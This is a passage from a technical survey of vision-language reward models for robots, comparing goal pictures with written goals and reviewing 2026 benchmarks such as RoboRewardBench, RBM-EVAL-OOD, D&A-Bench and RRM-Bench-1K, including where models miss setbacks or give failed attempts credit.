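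Cui and colleagues then used CLIP similarity to internet photographs as a reward for learning from recorded attempts. The resulting policies reached 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for plain imitation. This experiment did not include drawings or text. The method works less well when the robot arm hides the object. It also does not suit goals defined by position, because a photograph from another kitchen can show that a door should be open but not where on this shelf a mug should go.

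### Making pictures and sentences interchangeable

CLIP learned from separate captioned pictures, so its training didn't cover what halfway to a goal looks like. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds this information to the shared space by training CLIP further on about 90,000 captioned video clips of people working in kitchens.

The training combines two losses. VIP's loss makes a frame's distance to the last frame of its clip reflect the time left. CLIP's loss pulls each caption towards the last frame of its own clip and away from the last frames of other clips. If a caption ends up close to its clip's last frame, a frame's distance to the caption should also measure progress.

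Ma and colleagues prove that if every training clip were its last frame repeated, VIP's loss with sentences as goals would equal CLIP's loss, apart from a constant. They therefore give the two losses equal weight and don't need to tune the balance.

LIV pays the robot for the change in similarity, as VIP does:

$$R = \frac{\cos\big(\phi(s_{t+1}), z\big) - \cos\big(\phi(s_t), z\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

The goal embedding $z$ can come from a picture or a sentence. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.98, so the formula multiplies each change in similarity by 50. If one step raises the similarity to a picture from 0.60 to 0.64 and the similarity to a sentence from 0.20 to 0.22, the reward is 2.0 for the picture and 1.0 for the sentence. The step counts as progress toward both goals, but a success threshold set for pictures would be wrong for sentences.

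Ma and colleagues compared goal pictures with goal sentences by plotting the distance to each over the course of a video. In one video, a robot lifts a hat unnecessarily high before putting it on a bottle, and the distances to the picture and the sentence both rise at that point. In another, a robot opens a fridge and then closes it. The picture shows the fridge closed and the sentence specifies an open one, so the two distances correctly move in opposite directions.

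The curves for sentences were generally less smooth. On videos of a robot in a toy kitchen, LIV tracked progress towards goal pictures reasonably well, but its language reward did not work until the researchers trained the model on recordings from that kitchen.

Success rates were measured only for goals given in words. In these tests, a planner tried sequences of actions and chose among them by reward. The tests used a simulated kitchen and a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs.

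| Reward model | Kitchen | Table |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, trained further with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, trained further with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, trained further with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

The further training used captioned robot data from the same settings, with 250 demonstrations in the kitchen and 50,000 random attempts at the table. Without this training, LIV solved almost none of the kitchen tasks. VIP, also without robot data, had solved about 30% of its tasks in the same simulator using goal images. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model needs more adaptation to a new scene when goals are given as sentences than when they are given as images.

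The GVL experiments support the same conclusion, since LIV came close to GVL only when the goal was an image. But that image was the last frame of the video itself, which is about as easy as a goal image can be.

The table also shows that two goal types can agree and still provide poor guidance along the way. When Ma and colleagues trained LIV further with CLIP's loss alone, the curves for pictures and sentences overlapped almost perfectly, but the scores in the middle of a demonstration became erratic because CLIP's loss aligns only the last frame with the caption.

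They also replaced the correct sentences with random ones, to check whether the rewards depended on the goal. In the kitchen, the success rate with the further-trained LIV fell from 20.0% to zero. With R3M, which had also trained on captioned videos of people, it rose from 8.8% to 12.1%, apparently because R3M was rewarding any visible change in the scene. A model can therefore take a type of goal as input, and even solve some tasks with it, while ignoring which goal it was given.

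### The same task in pictures and in written steps

A modern vision-language model can take pictures and text in one prompt, so it needs no separate encoder for each goal type. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measure whether such models use both equally well. Their test, Progress-Bench, has 3,325 images from 240 recordings of human-controlled robots doing tasks. The model receives a demonstration and a single image, and must estimate what percentage of the task is complete.

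The demonstration is either a set of key frames or a list of written steps, each with its percentage. If two neighbouring steps are at 40% and 60%, an image from halfway between them should get 50%. Some of the picture tests use the same camera as the demonstration, and others use a different one. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimates and the true order within each recording, where 1 is perfect.

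| Model | Pictures, same camera | Pictures, different camera | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM-3B | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.839 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.430 | 0.289 | 0.075 |

Pictures worked better than written steps for 11 of the 13 general models. One of the two exceptions did badly with both, and the other's correlation with written steps was undefined. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may have a smaller gap.

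Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a task in which a robot takes a pumpkin out of a pot. The robot handles the pot's lid in the first and fourth steps. A picture of each step shows where the pumpkin is, but the text describes only the action. To tell the two steps apart from the text, the model has to infer that the pumpkin left the pot in between.

Guiding a model's reasoning recovers some of the lost accuracy. In one experiment, the prompt told each model to find the demonstration step closest to the image and then estimate progress from there. When the steps were written, this instruction raised the correlation for every general model that had a defined correlation without it. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.558 to 0.601, still far below its result with pictures. When the steps were pictures, the instruction helped only 7 of the 13 models.

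ProgressLM-3B is Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training in the same two-stage method on 45,000 examples from other tasks. Over both camera settings, its correlation rose from 0.328 to 0.901 with pictures. With written steps, it rose from 0.075 to 0.639. One small model can therefore handle both forms better than GPT-5 did, but the gap between its correlations for the two forms remained about 0.26. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 0.13 to 0.35 after training, although the final stage was shorter than for the 3B model.

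Progress-Bench probably overstates the advantage of pictures. Each test image comes from the same attempt as the demonstration, so every object is in the same position and the model can do well by finding the most similar key frame. A user's demonstration would come from a separate attempt, perhaps in another room. Changing only the camera removed most of the advantage for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

The test also compares two forms of demonstration rather than a goal image with an instruction. A list of steps with percentages is much longer than an instruction such as "Open the drawer", and a series of key frames contains more than a single goal image. All the recordings are of expert demonstrations, so the results don't show which form is better for recognising failed attempts. The model can answer that progress can't be judged when the demonstration and the image don't match, but recognising a failed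 attempt at the right task is a different problem.

### Most current models are tested in words alone

Researchers test most current reward models only with written goals. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues cite 23 works that use language goals, 7 that use goal images or similar visual references, and 6 that use demonstrations. No work appears in more than one list, although LIV, listed under language, and the method of Cui and colleagues, listed under images, each accept both language and image goals.

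Comparisons often test models only on language goals, even when the models can also use images, as with Robo-Dopamine in the Robometer experiments. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) also uses Robo-Dopamine and LIV as baselines for language goals. These comparisons don't show how well the models use other types of goal.

The benchmark by Liang and colleagues has the same gap. Their definition of a reward model allows goals given as language, images, demonstrations or structured descriptions, but the benchmark defines its tasks with written instructions. It varies the camera view, the task scope and how general models receive the video, but not the goal type. Changing how a model receives the video shifted one accuracy measure by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the form of the goal may matter too.

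Some recent work uses visual goals again. *Yuheng* (2026) introduces a model that measures progress against reference key frames in its prompt. The model learns from labels based on the meaning of each stage rather than elapsed time. Like ProgressLM, it uses pictures to show the intermediate stages that a short instruction leaves out.

Tests that give goals only in language leave the cause of many errors unclear. If a robot puts the wrong mug on a shelf and gets a high score, the instruction may have been ambiguous, or the reward model may have failed to tell which mug it was. Giving the same model a photograph of the right mug on the shelf as the goal would help show which. If the score stayed high, the wording was probably not the main problem.

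It is also unknown whether scores are comparable across goal types. Suppose a robot stops when its score reaches 0.9. If the same finished attempt scores 0.95 with a sentence as the goal and 0.70 with a photograph, the robot will stop when given the sentence but carry on when given the photograph, perhaps undoing its own work. A model could rank attempts perfectly within each goal type and still have this problem.

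To test whether one model can serve several types of goal, researchers would have to score the same successful and failed rollouts several times with that model, changing only the goal type. The goals should include a sentence, a photograph from the robot's own workspace, a photograph from elsewhere and a video of a separate attempt. Cui and colleagues came close to this test in 2022, but they scored single images with networks that are now old. Progress-Bench uses newer models but has no failed attempts. Neither experiment measures how well a current reward model ranks successful and failed rollouts when a picture replaces a sentence as the goal.

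## How accurately the models score goals they were not trained on

Three benchmarks from 2026 test how well reward models score written goals outside their training data, and they differ in what is new to the models. RoboRewardBench pairs new tasks with familiar robots. RBM-EVAL-OOD has new scenes and some new robots, but mostly everyday tasks. D&A-Bench has unusual tasks on a single robot. Each benchmark comes from a team that also tested its own reward model on it, and that model ranked first every time.

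### New tasks on familiar robots

RoboRewardBench has 2,831 test videos from 23 collections of robot videos, all of which also supplied videos for RoboReward's training data. Lee and colleagues split each collection by task description, so no description in the test set also appears in the training set. A test video may therefore pair a new description with a robot, table and camera angle that appeared in training. Some test tasks may also closely resemble training tasks, because differently worded descriptions of nearly the same action can end up on opposite sides of the split.

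For 1,000 of the videos, the grades from 1 to 5 come from RoboArena's human evaluators. The other videos are successful demonstrations or clipped and relabelled versions of them. One person checked each test example, and the researchers discarded it if that person rejected the grade. The checker could see the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it, which may have discouraged disagreement. Discarding disputed examples also tends to remove the hardest ones, so the models' errors would probably be larger on videos that had not been filtered this way.

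The table gives the mean absolute error for nine of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues ranked in January 2026.

| Model | All collections | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
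| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would be off by 1.2 grades on average. The best models are clearly better, but they are still off by about two-thirds of a grade.

GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model also helped to make the synthetic failures and rejected any whose grade it disagreed with. Its error was 0.2 lower than Qwen3-VL 8B's overall, but slightly higher on RoboArena, where people assigned the grades. The larger GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5 mini. We would expect this pattern if the labels favoured GPT-5 mini, although the RoboArena videos differ from the rest in other ways as well.

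RoboReward may also benefit from the labels. It learned the difference between a 3 and a 4 from training examples, whereas a general model has only the written definitions. Training Qwen3-VL 8B on these examples reduced its error by 25% over all collections but by only 9% on RoboArena. Some of the 25% reduction probably comes from learning how the synthetic failures were graded, which would not help the model score a new robot in a home kitchen.

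The overall error also depends on the averaging method. Lee and colleagues weight each collection equally, so RoboArena gets only 1/23 of the weight even though it supplies 35% of the videos. GPT-5 mini had a lower error than RoboReward 8B on 12 of the 23 collections. If every video counted equally, RoboReward 8B's overall lead would grow, with an error of about 0.70 against GPT-5 mini's 0.76.

Error varies much more between robots and scenes than between the top two models. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.100 on one collection of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a two-armed robot at the University of Tokyo. That robot has only two kinds of task, reaching for a towel and unfolding it, so the model was probably trained on one and tested on the other. GPT-5 mini had an even larger error on this robot, 1.592. Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that RoboReward 8B started from, had an error of 1.085, so the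 training made it less accurate on this robot.

That was unusual, since RoboReward 8B had a lower error than Qwen3-VL 8B on 19 collections, the same error on one and a higher error on three. This is good evidence that robot training usually helps with new tasks on familiar robots. But because the error was higher on some collections, someone with a particular robot can't rely on the average.

### New scenes and robots

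*Robometer* avoids this overlap by comparing reward models on a separate set of test videos, RBM-EVAL-OOD (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). The developers recorded these videos specially, so no model in the comparison could have been trained on them. The cameras and scenes are new, as are some of the robots.

The size of the test set is uncertain. The paper's text gives 976 rollouts, but the six robot collections it lists add up to 571, and Memmel and colleagues later reported costs for 567.

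The RBM-EVAL-OOD tasks include folding a towel, putting bread in an oven, unzipping a pencil case and stirring a pot. Robometer's training data were so broad that they almost certainly contained some of these actions. A good result on these tasks is therefore stronger evidence of generalisation to new scenes and robots than to new goals.

For each task, people recorded attempts and classed them as failed, suboptimal or successful. Kendall's tau compares this order with the order of a model's final scores, so nobody had to give an exact score to partial progress such as a half-folded towel. But a model can get a perfect tau while giving every failure 0.8 and every success 0.9, so tau does not measure whether a fixed threshold can be used to recognise success.

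This version of tau gives no credit for ties. If RoboReward grades both a clumsy success and a clean one as 5, that pair counts towards the total but adds nothing to tau. Robometer's continuous score rarely produces ties, which gives it some advantage over a model with five grades.

Robometer scored 0.64 and the two RoboReward models scored about 0.5. The zero-shot methods did much worse, with 0.19 for GVL using GPT-5 mini and 0.13 for TOPReward. Robometer's results varied from 0.48 on a pair of small Koch arms to 0.87 on an SO-101 arm. On the Koch arms, a version trained only on RoboReward's data did better (0.53), so the extra training data did not help everywhere.

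RoboReward 8B was much more accurate than the 4B version on RoboRewardBench, but slightly worse here (0.47 against 0.50). The larger model may have learned more about the collections that supplied both its training videos and those in RoboRewardBench, without becoming better at judging videos from elsewhere.

GPT-5 mini went from second place to near the bottom. Robometer attributes larger models' good results on RoboRewardBench to the benchmark's five coarse grades and its focus on the final frame. GVL's shuffled frames probably matter as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about as old as GPT-5 mini, later scored 0.28 on RBM-EVAL-OOD with a plain prompt. That is still low, but it suggests that a general model could have done better than GVL's 0.19 at the time.

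In a separate test on the same videos, both Robometer and GPT-5 mini were more accurate at rejecting the wrong task than at recognising a worse attempt at the right one. When Robometer compared two videos directly, it picked the right one 97.6% of the time if one showed a different task, and 82.5% of the time if both showed the same task done with different quality. GPT-5 mini, given only the last frame of each video, scored 65.1% and 55.5%.

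Without further training, Robometer had a tau of 0.44 on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections that covers 16 tasks and 53 scenes. This was well below its result on RBM-EVAL-OOD. After further training on RoboFAC, its tau rose to 0.80, while Robometer's base model, Qwen3-VL 4B, reached only 0.10 after the same training. Robometer's earlier training had therefore taught it something about robot failures that carried over to RoboFAC, but not enough to score them well without further training.

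### Unusual tasks on one robot

Memmel and colleagues made D&A-Bench to be new to every model they tested. They used an iPhone to film a two-armed robot attempting 14 tasks whose outcomes depend on small details. The tasks include weighing out coffee beans (described earlier), spelling MAP with blocks, and unplugging only the white cable. Thirteen of the tasks have two successful and two failed rollouts each, and the other has one of each, for a total of 54.

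The results are again values of Kendall's tau.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.56 |
| Plain prompt with Gemini 3 Flash | about 0.44 |
| RoboReward | 0.43 |
| GVL with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.27 |
| TOPReward with an 8B Qwen model | 0.24 |

D&A, which has the model describe the video before it judges the task, did better than either robot-trained model, but the benchmark is very small. If the ranking compares only attempts at the same task, it contains 53 pairs of one success and one failure. Correcting one wrongly ordered pair raises tau by 2/53, or about 0.04, so D&A's lead over Robometer is about three pairs. Memmel and colleagues scored each rollout with ten wordings of the instruction, but this added no rollouts.

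The tasks also favour general models, because they call for abilities that a model can learn from the internet, such as counting blocks, reading a digital scale and knowing what an assembled toy car looks like. Even a plain prompt did as well as RoboReward, which Memmel and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's emphasis on understanding scenes and language. They developed D&A themselves and may have chosen tasks that suit it, though four of them also worked on Robometer and had little reason to want it to do badly.

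The result still suggests that robot training helps with unfamiliar tasks. Robometer has only 4 billion parameters and had not trained on these tasks or videos, yet it beat Gemini 3 Flash with the plain prompt.

### Stronger base models

Memmel and colleagues also ran D&A with GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the results with the best score from a robot-trained model on each benchmark. Lower scores are better on RoboRewardBench, and higher scores are better on the other two.

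| Benchmark | Best robot-trained model | D&A with a Gemini Flash model | D&A with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboRewardBench (error) | 0.665 (RoboReward 8B) | 0.70 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.63 |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD (tau) | 0.65 (Robometer) | 0.63 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.71 |
| D&A-Bench (tau) | 0.56 (Robometer) | 0.67 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.79 |

D&A beats the robot-trained models on all three benchmarks when it uses GPT-6 Astra, but only on D&A-Bench when it uses the cheaper Flash models. Memmel and colleagues' own comparison on RoboRewardBench is more favourable to D&A with Gemini 3 Flash because it includes RoboReward 4B, whose error is 0.85, but leaves out the 8B version.

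It is unclear how much D&A contributed to the results on RoboRewardBench. It reduced Gemini 3 Flash's error from 0.92 to 0.70. But GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had an error of 0.66 with a plain prompt, and 0.63 at its highest reasoning setting. D&A with the newer GPT-6 Astra therefore only equals the best plain-prompt result.

On RBM-EVAL-OOD, D&A did slightly better with Gemini 4 Argon (0.73) than with GPT-6 Astra. However, Gemini 4 Argon's training data may have included the benchmark, so the GPT-6 Astra result is safer to cite.

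They also checked whether D&A helps only because it makes the model think for longer. This is unlikely, because when they lowered the reasoning setting from medium to low, three of four Gemini models did better on RBM-EVAL-OOD and one did slightly worse. But the change moved tau by up to 0.09, more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over Robometer, so that lead could easily depend on details of the setup.

### Different words for the same goal

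Two findings on the effect of rewording a goal seem to conflict. Jeung and colleagues, who introduced RoboRMBench, found that rewording can change a model's output for the same video. But rewording barely affected the accuracy of Krack and colleagues' small reward model.

New wording can change a model's individual verdicts without changing its accuracy. Suppose a model judges 100 videos, and new wording makes five correct verdicts wrong and five wrong verdicts correct. Its accuracy is the same, but ten verdicts have changed. A robot in training is rewarded according to the individual verdicts, so it could get a reward under one wording and nothing under another for the same behaviour.

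RoboRewardBench can't reveal this problem because it doesn't test alternative wordings of the same goal. Lee and colleagues also had a language model correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, so the results apply to cleaner text than many users would type.

D&A-Bench is better suited to the question. Each task has one handwritten instruction and nine paraphrases by Gemini 3 Flash, which vary in vocabulary and specificity. But Memmel and colleagues combine all the wordings into one tau for each model, so a low value could mean that the model misjudged the videos or that its scores changed with the wording. Counting how often a model's scores switch between ranking a success above a failure and ranking it below, across the ten wordings, would separate these two problems, and the benchmark already has the recordings needed. The paraphrases may also slightly favour D&A, since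 Gemini 3 Flash is its default base model.

### Whether robot training still helps

In January 2026, the evidence favoured training on robot data. RoboReward 8B led the RoboRewardBench ranking, and the only general model close to it had helped to make the labels. *Robometer*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July, added further support, with a tau more than three times that of any zero-shot method it tested. By November, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had scored higher than both robot-trained models on their own benchmarks.

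Much of this change came from better general models. With a plain prompt, tau on RBM-EVAL-OOD rose from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly above RoboReward. On RoboRewardBench, the plain-prompt error fell from 0.89 for GPT-5.2 to 0.66 for GPT-5.5, two models less than five months apart. Prompting with D&A also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's tau from 0.52 to 0.62 at the same reasoning setting.

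Robot training still helps when the base model stays the same. The comparison between D&A and Robometer does not test this, because it changes both the method and the base model, and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL inside Robometer. On RoboRewardBench, Qwen3-VL 4B had an error of 1.03 before robot training and 0.85 after RoboReward's training. A version of Robometer trained on the same data reduced the error to 0.75, so the training method can still improve without more data or a larger model.

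The same training is less certain to help a frontier model, which may already have much of the knowledge it would gain from robot videos. Another reason for doubt is that doubling the size of RoboReward's base model did not improve its results on RBM-EVAL-OOD. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a robotics model, came only eleventh on RoboRewardBench in January, so training on robot data in general may be less useful than training on grading success and failure.

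The term "zero-shot" is also becoming less precise. It means that the user did no further training, but the model's developer may have trained it on robot data. Google advertises Gemini 4 Argon as a way to score robot progress. If its training included labelled robot videos, its good results are partly evidence for training on robot data.

A fairer comparison would use one open model to score the same rollouts with a plain prompt, with D&A's prompts, and after training on robot successes and failures. Each version should receive the same frames and use an equally fine scale, so that ties don't count against one of them. This would separate the effect of training from the effect of the base model. A second comparison could test which complete system is best. D&A could reasonably use GPT-6 Astra in that test, because the ability to switch to a better model is one of its main advantages.

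The test rollouts would have to come from tasks, scenes and robots new to all the models, and preferably from people with no reward model of their own in the comparison. There should also be enough of them to report results for each robot separately. How large a difference must be to matter depends on how the scores are used. In their own test of 27 reward models on natural robot attempts, Liang and colleagues found that the strongest final scores already rank whole rollouts well enough for selecting and filtering data.

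## What the models get wrong and why unfamiliar goals expose it

In a video of a robot successfully opening a drawer, the time elapsed, the distance the arm has moved and the width of the opening all increase together, so a reward model trained on such videos can get a low error by tracking any of them. Suppose the drawer slides out steadily over ten seconds. At 5 seconds the correct progress score is 0.5, and a model that tracks only time also returns 0.5. If the gripper slips off the handle at that point and the arm completes its movement without the drawer, a model that tracks only time or arm movement would return a final score of 1.0, even though the drawer is still half closed.

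An unfamiliar goal probably makes this error more likely. If the training videos included many open drawers, the model may have learned what an open drawer looks like. For a goal outside its training data, it may rely mostly on cues that all its training tasks shared, such as time and motion. *GIFT*, by Amin and colleagues, describes a related problem in which a learned reward may return arbitrary values for scenes with objects or layouts absent from its training data.

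### A benchmark that separates the cues

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around rollouts in which these cues disagree. It accompanies their survey, which sorts reward models into five families by what their output measures. Outcome models, such as RoboReward with its grades, judge whether a task is done. Absolute progress models, such as GVL, estimate how much of the task is complete. Relative models, such as Robo-Dopamine with its hops, compare two moments or attempts. Temporal value models, such as RynnValue with its seconds remaining, estimate how an attempt is going relative to its own course. Hybrid models, such as Robometer, combine several of these outputs. Because the outputs differ so much, the benchmark mostly tests whether a model ranks two rollouts correctly or gets the direction of a change right.

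The dataset contains 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five robots. The rollouts come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on physical robots, so the failures are the policies' own mistakes. Annotators marked when a robot completed a required step and when it undid one, and a program turned these marks into a progress curve that can fall as well as rise. Sampled once a second, the curves contain 17,381 changes, of which 1,702 (9.8%) are falls.

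A model that always answered "rising" would therefore be right 90.2% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers average the F1 scores for rises and falls. Always answering "rising" scores 0.95 on rises and 0 on falls, for an average of 0.47. They tested 27 evaluators: 19 built for robots, seven general vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. Of the 18 robot evaluators that could work from a single camera, half scored below 0.47.

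### Motion without an effect

In one rollout, a robot had to water a plant. It made the watering motion without watering the plant, and the can later tipped over. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine models gave this video. Six of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their score after the failed watering.

To measure such errors across rollouts, they count a failure as receiving false credit if its final score reaches the median for complete successes at the same task. Some of the 34 failures involved a wrong object or destination. Some models mostly avoided this error. Flora-Rewarder, a large model trained to grade rollouts (and a different method from Xu and colleagues' FLORA), gave false credit to one failure (3%), GPT-6.1 Sol to 6% and Robometer to 9%. But TOPReward gave false credit to 56%, and VLAC-8B, which adds up estimated changes between neighbouring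 frames, to 72%.

In the appendix to *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues describe a robot that failed to grasp a drawer's handle and toppled to one side, leaving the drawer closed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded the attempt 5 out of 5. When the researchers then asked the model to describe the video in detail, it correctly listed a wooden box, metal bowls and a can labelled "Green Beans", but it also described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

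The model's other two errors had similar causes. When it underrated the opened drawer, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. When the toy monkey was still held above the towel, it described the robot placing the monkey on the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

These descriptions suggest a problem with D&A, in which the model describes a video before it receives the goal. The request to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 didn't mention the goal either, and the model still described a grasp that never happened. Withholding the goal can remove a bias toward agreeing with the user, but it can't correct a misreading of the video. However, Lee and colleagues chose these three examples to illustrate failures, and Google has since released a newer robotics model.

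### The wrong object or the wrong place

In another rollout, a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, but Claude Opus 5.5's score still rose to full progress. Scores from several robot-trained models fell at the release but then rose again, and only one of the nine plotted models ended with a score near zero.

This was the hardest case for judging progress from moment to moment. On these rollouts, 19 of 26 evaluators did worse than always answering "rising". The general models reported falling progress much more often after the robot dropped something than at other times, but hardly more often after it put something in the wrong place. They detected between 4% and 35% of the declines in progress caused by wrong placements when they compared two frames at a time, and at most 6% when they scored a whole video. Some robot-trained models did better, but none detected more than half. Liang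 and colleagues point out that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

A more direct test keeps the video fixed and changes the goal. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with successful rollouts of 35 tasks by two-armed robots, some simulated and some physical. It changes the object, action, placement or another constraint in the instruction, then checks whether the model's score rises more under the original instruction than under the altered one. The table shows how often it did. Guessing would give 50%.

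| Model | Object changed | Action changed | Placement changed | Constraint changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 80.8% | 95.4% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| RynnValue-4B | 78.7% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0% | 89.8% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2% | 94.1% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| Robometer | 54.3% | 84.8% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

Robometer barely detected when the instruction named the wrong object. Luo and colleagues measured a similarly weak result for it, an AUROC of 0.539, on rollouts that opened the wrong drawer. GPT-6.1 Sol's result for objects is a little better than it looks, because it scored the two instructions equally in 11% of its comparisons and the test counts ties as errors.

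Robo-Dopamine gave the same score under the original and altered instructions more than half the time. But it had also received a demonstration of the original task, which contradicted the altered instruction, and it isn't obvious which one the model should have followed.

Liang and colleagues' results suggest that the problem goes beyond conflict between the goal image and the instruction. The researchers narrowed some instructions to one part of a task, such as a single object. When the robot has finished only that part, the narrow instruction should score higher than the full one. General models that scored whole videos ranked the two correctly in 68% to 90% of 322 comparisons, while Robo-Dopamine's models did so in only 29% to 38%. The researchers gave Robo-Dopamine's models a blank goal image, so no picture contradicted the words, but the models also lacked a type of input they were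 designed to use.

### A result that the robot loses again

One robot put books back on a shelf and then knocked the shelf over. The scores from five of nine models fell to 0.05 or below, but two models gave higher final scores than they had before the shelf fell.

Another robot failed three times to put a flower in a vase before two flowers stayed in. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose each time the robot carried a flower and fell when the carrying stopped, whether or not the flower was in the vase. In this video, following the robot's motion made the final score too low, near zero with half the task complete.

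The models generally responded better to lost results than to wrong placements. The 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68% of the falls after such a loss, Robometer detected 55%, and RoboReward detected none. These percentages are rough because all 66 falls came from seven rollouts.

RoboValue includes an artificial version of this case, in which a successful video plays forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. A model that tracked only elapsed time would have a correlation with progress of 1 in the forward half and −1 in the reversed half, for an average of 0. Robometer averaged 0.89. TOPReward, run on a 32-billion-parameter model, averaged only 0.25, despite a value-order correlation of 0.94 on ordinary successes.

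Robometer caught only 26% of all falls on RRM-Bench-1K, although its other result looks excellent. Its training included rewound videos, so this is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise artificial setbacks and still miss natural ones. Part of the gap may arise simply because Robometer read eight frames from each video, and a brief setback can happen between two of them.

A model can also lower its score when the robot hasn't lost any progress. Liu and colleagues tested successful rollouts in which the robot repeats actions and returns to scenes that look much like earlier ones. Robometer's value-order correlation fell from 0.86 on ordinary successes to 0.02 on these rollouts, while GPT-6.1 Sol still reached 0.90. To score such tasks, a model has to track completed steps and detect when the robot undoes one.

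### A camera that can't see the outcome

The evidence a model needs is often out of view. Annotators judged that 402 of the 1,117 videos in RRM-Bench-1K showed only part of the evidence needed to judge the task, or too little of it. In one success, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. A camera in front showed every step, but the camera on the robot's wrist faced the front of the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera. The wrist video justified neither a high score nor a low one, so the right response was that the outcome was not visible.

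None of the 27 evaluators could do that. When Liang and colleagues compared clear and obstructed views of the same rollouts, 24 of 26 evaluators did worse with the obstructed view. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general models still output "rising" for 55% to 99% of the changes when comparing two frames.

For the general models, though, this limitation comes partly from the prompts. One prompt required them to choose between a rise and a fall, and explicitly ruled out abstaining. The other required a number for every frame. With the second prompt, the models' scores stayed almost flat on the 22 videos, which is about the best answer it allowed. The general models might abstain sensibly if the prompt let them, but the robot-trained models would need a new output to do so.

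Extra cameras help some models. With an obstructed view plus two others, Robo-Dopamine did better than with a single clear view.

### Whole rollouts and single moments

Despite these errors, the best final scores are useful for comparing complete rollouts. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues selected the rollout with the highest final score. With GPT-6.1 Sol's scores, the selected rollout was the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When they kept the top tenth of all rollouts by Robometer's score, every one was a complete success. With RoboReward's scores, 93% of the top tenth were successes, compared with an expected 47% for a random tenth.

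Scores within a rollout are much less reliable. In the table, the general models scored whole videos. Tau compares final scores with how much of the task the robot completed, and the last two columns concern decreases in task progress.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |
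| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 51% | 15% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B | 0.598 | 0.311 | 52% | 16% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 50% | 11% |
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | none predicted |

GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a setback, but it missed three-quarters of them. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 caught about half, but raised five false alarms for every real setback. About 10% of all changes were setbacks, so random predictions of a setback would be right about 10% of the time, and TOPReward's were hardly more accurate. RoboReward has only five grades, so its output often stayed the same when the robot gained or lost progress.

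The last row of the table is the clock-only "model" described earlier. Real models also show a slight bias towards elapsed time. On 131 rollouts in which progress fell at some point or stopped short of completion, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with true progress. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

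Making a robot-trained model larger had little effect. Where a method came in two sizes, the larger one changed the average F1 score by between −0.007 and +0.027, and Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone won't fix these errors. Results from the general models make that conclusion less certain. The more capable ones did better at scoring whole videos, with average F1 scores of 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.62 for Claude Opus 5.5, though these models may differ in more than size.

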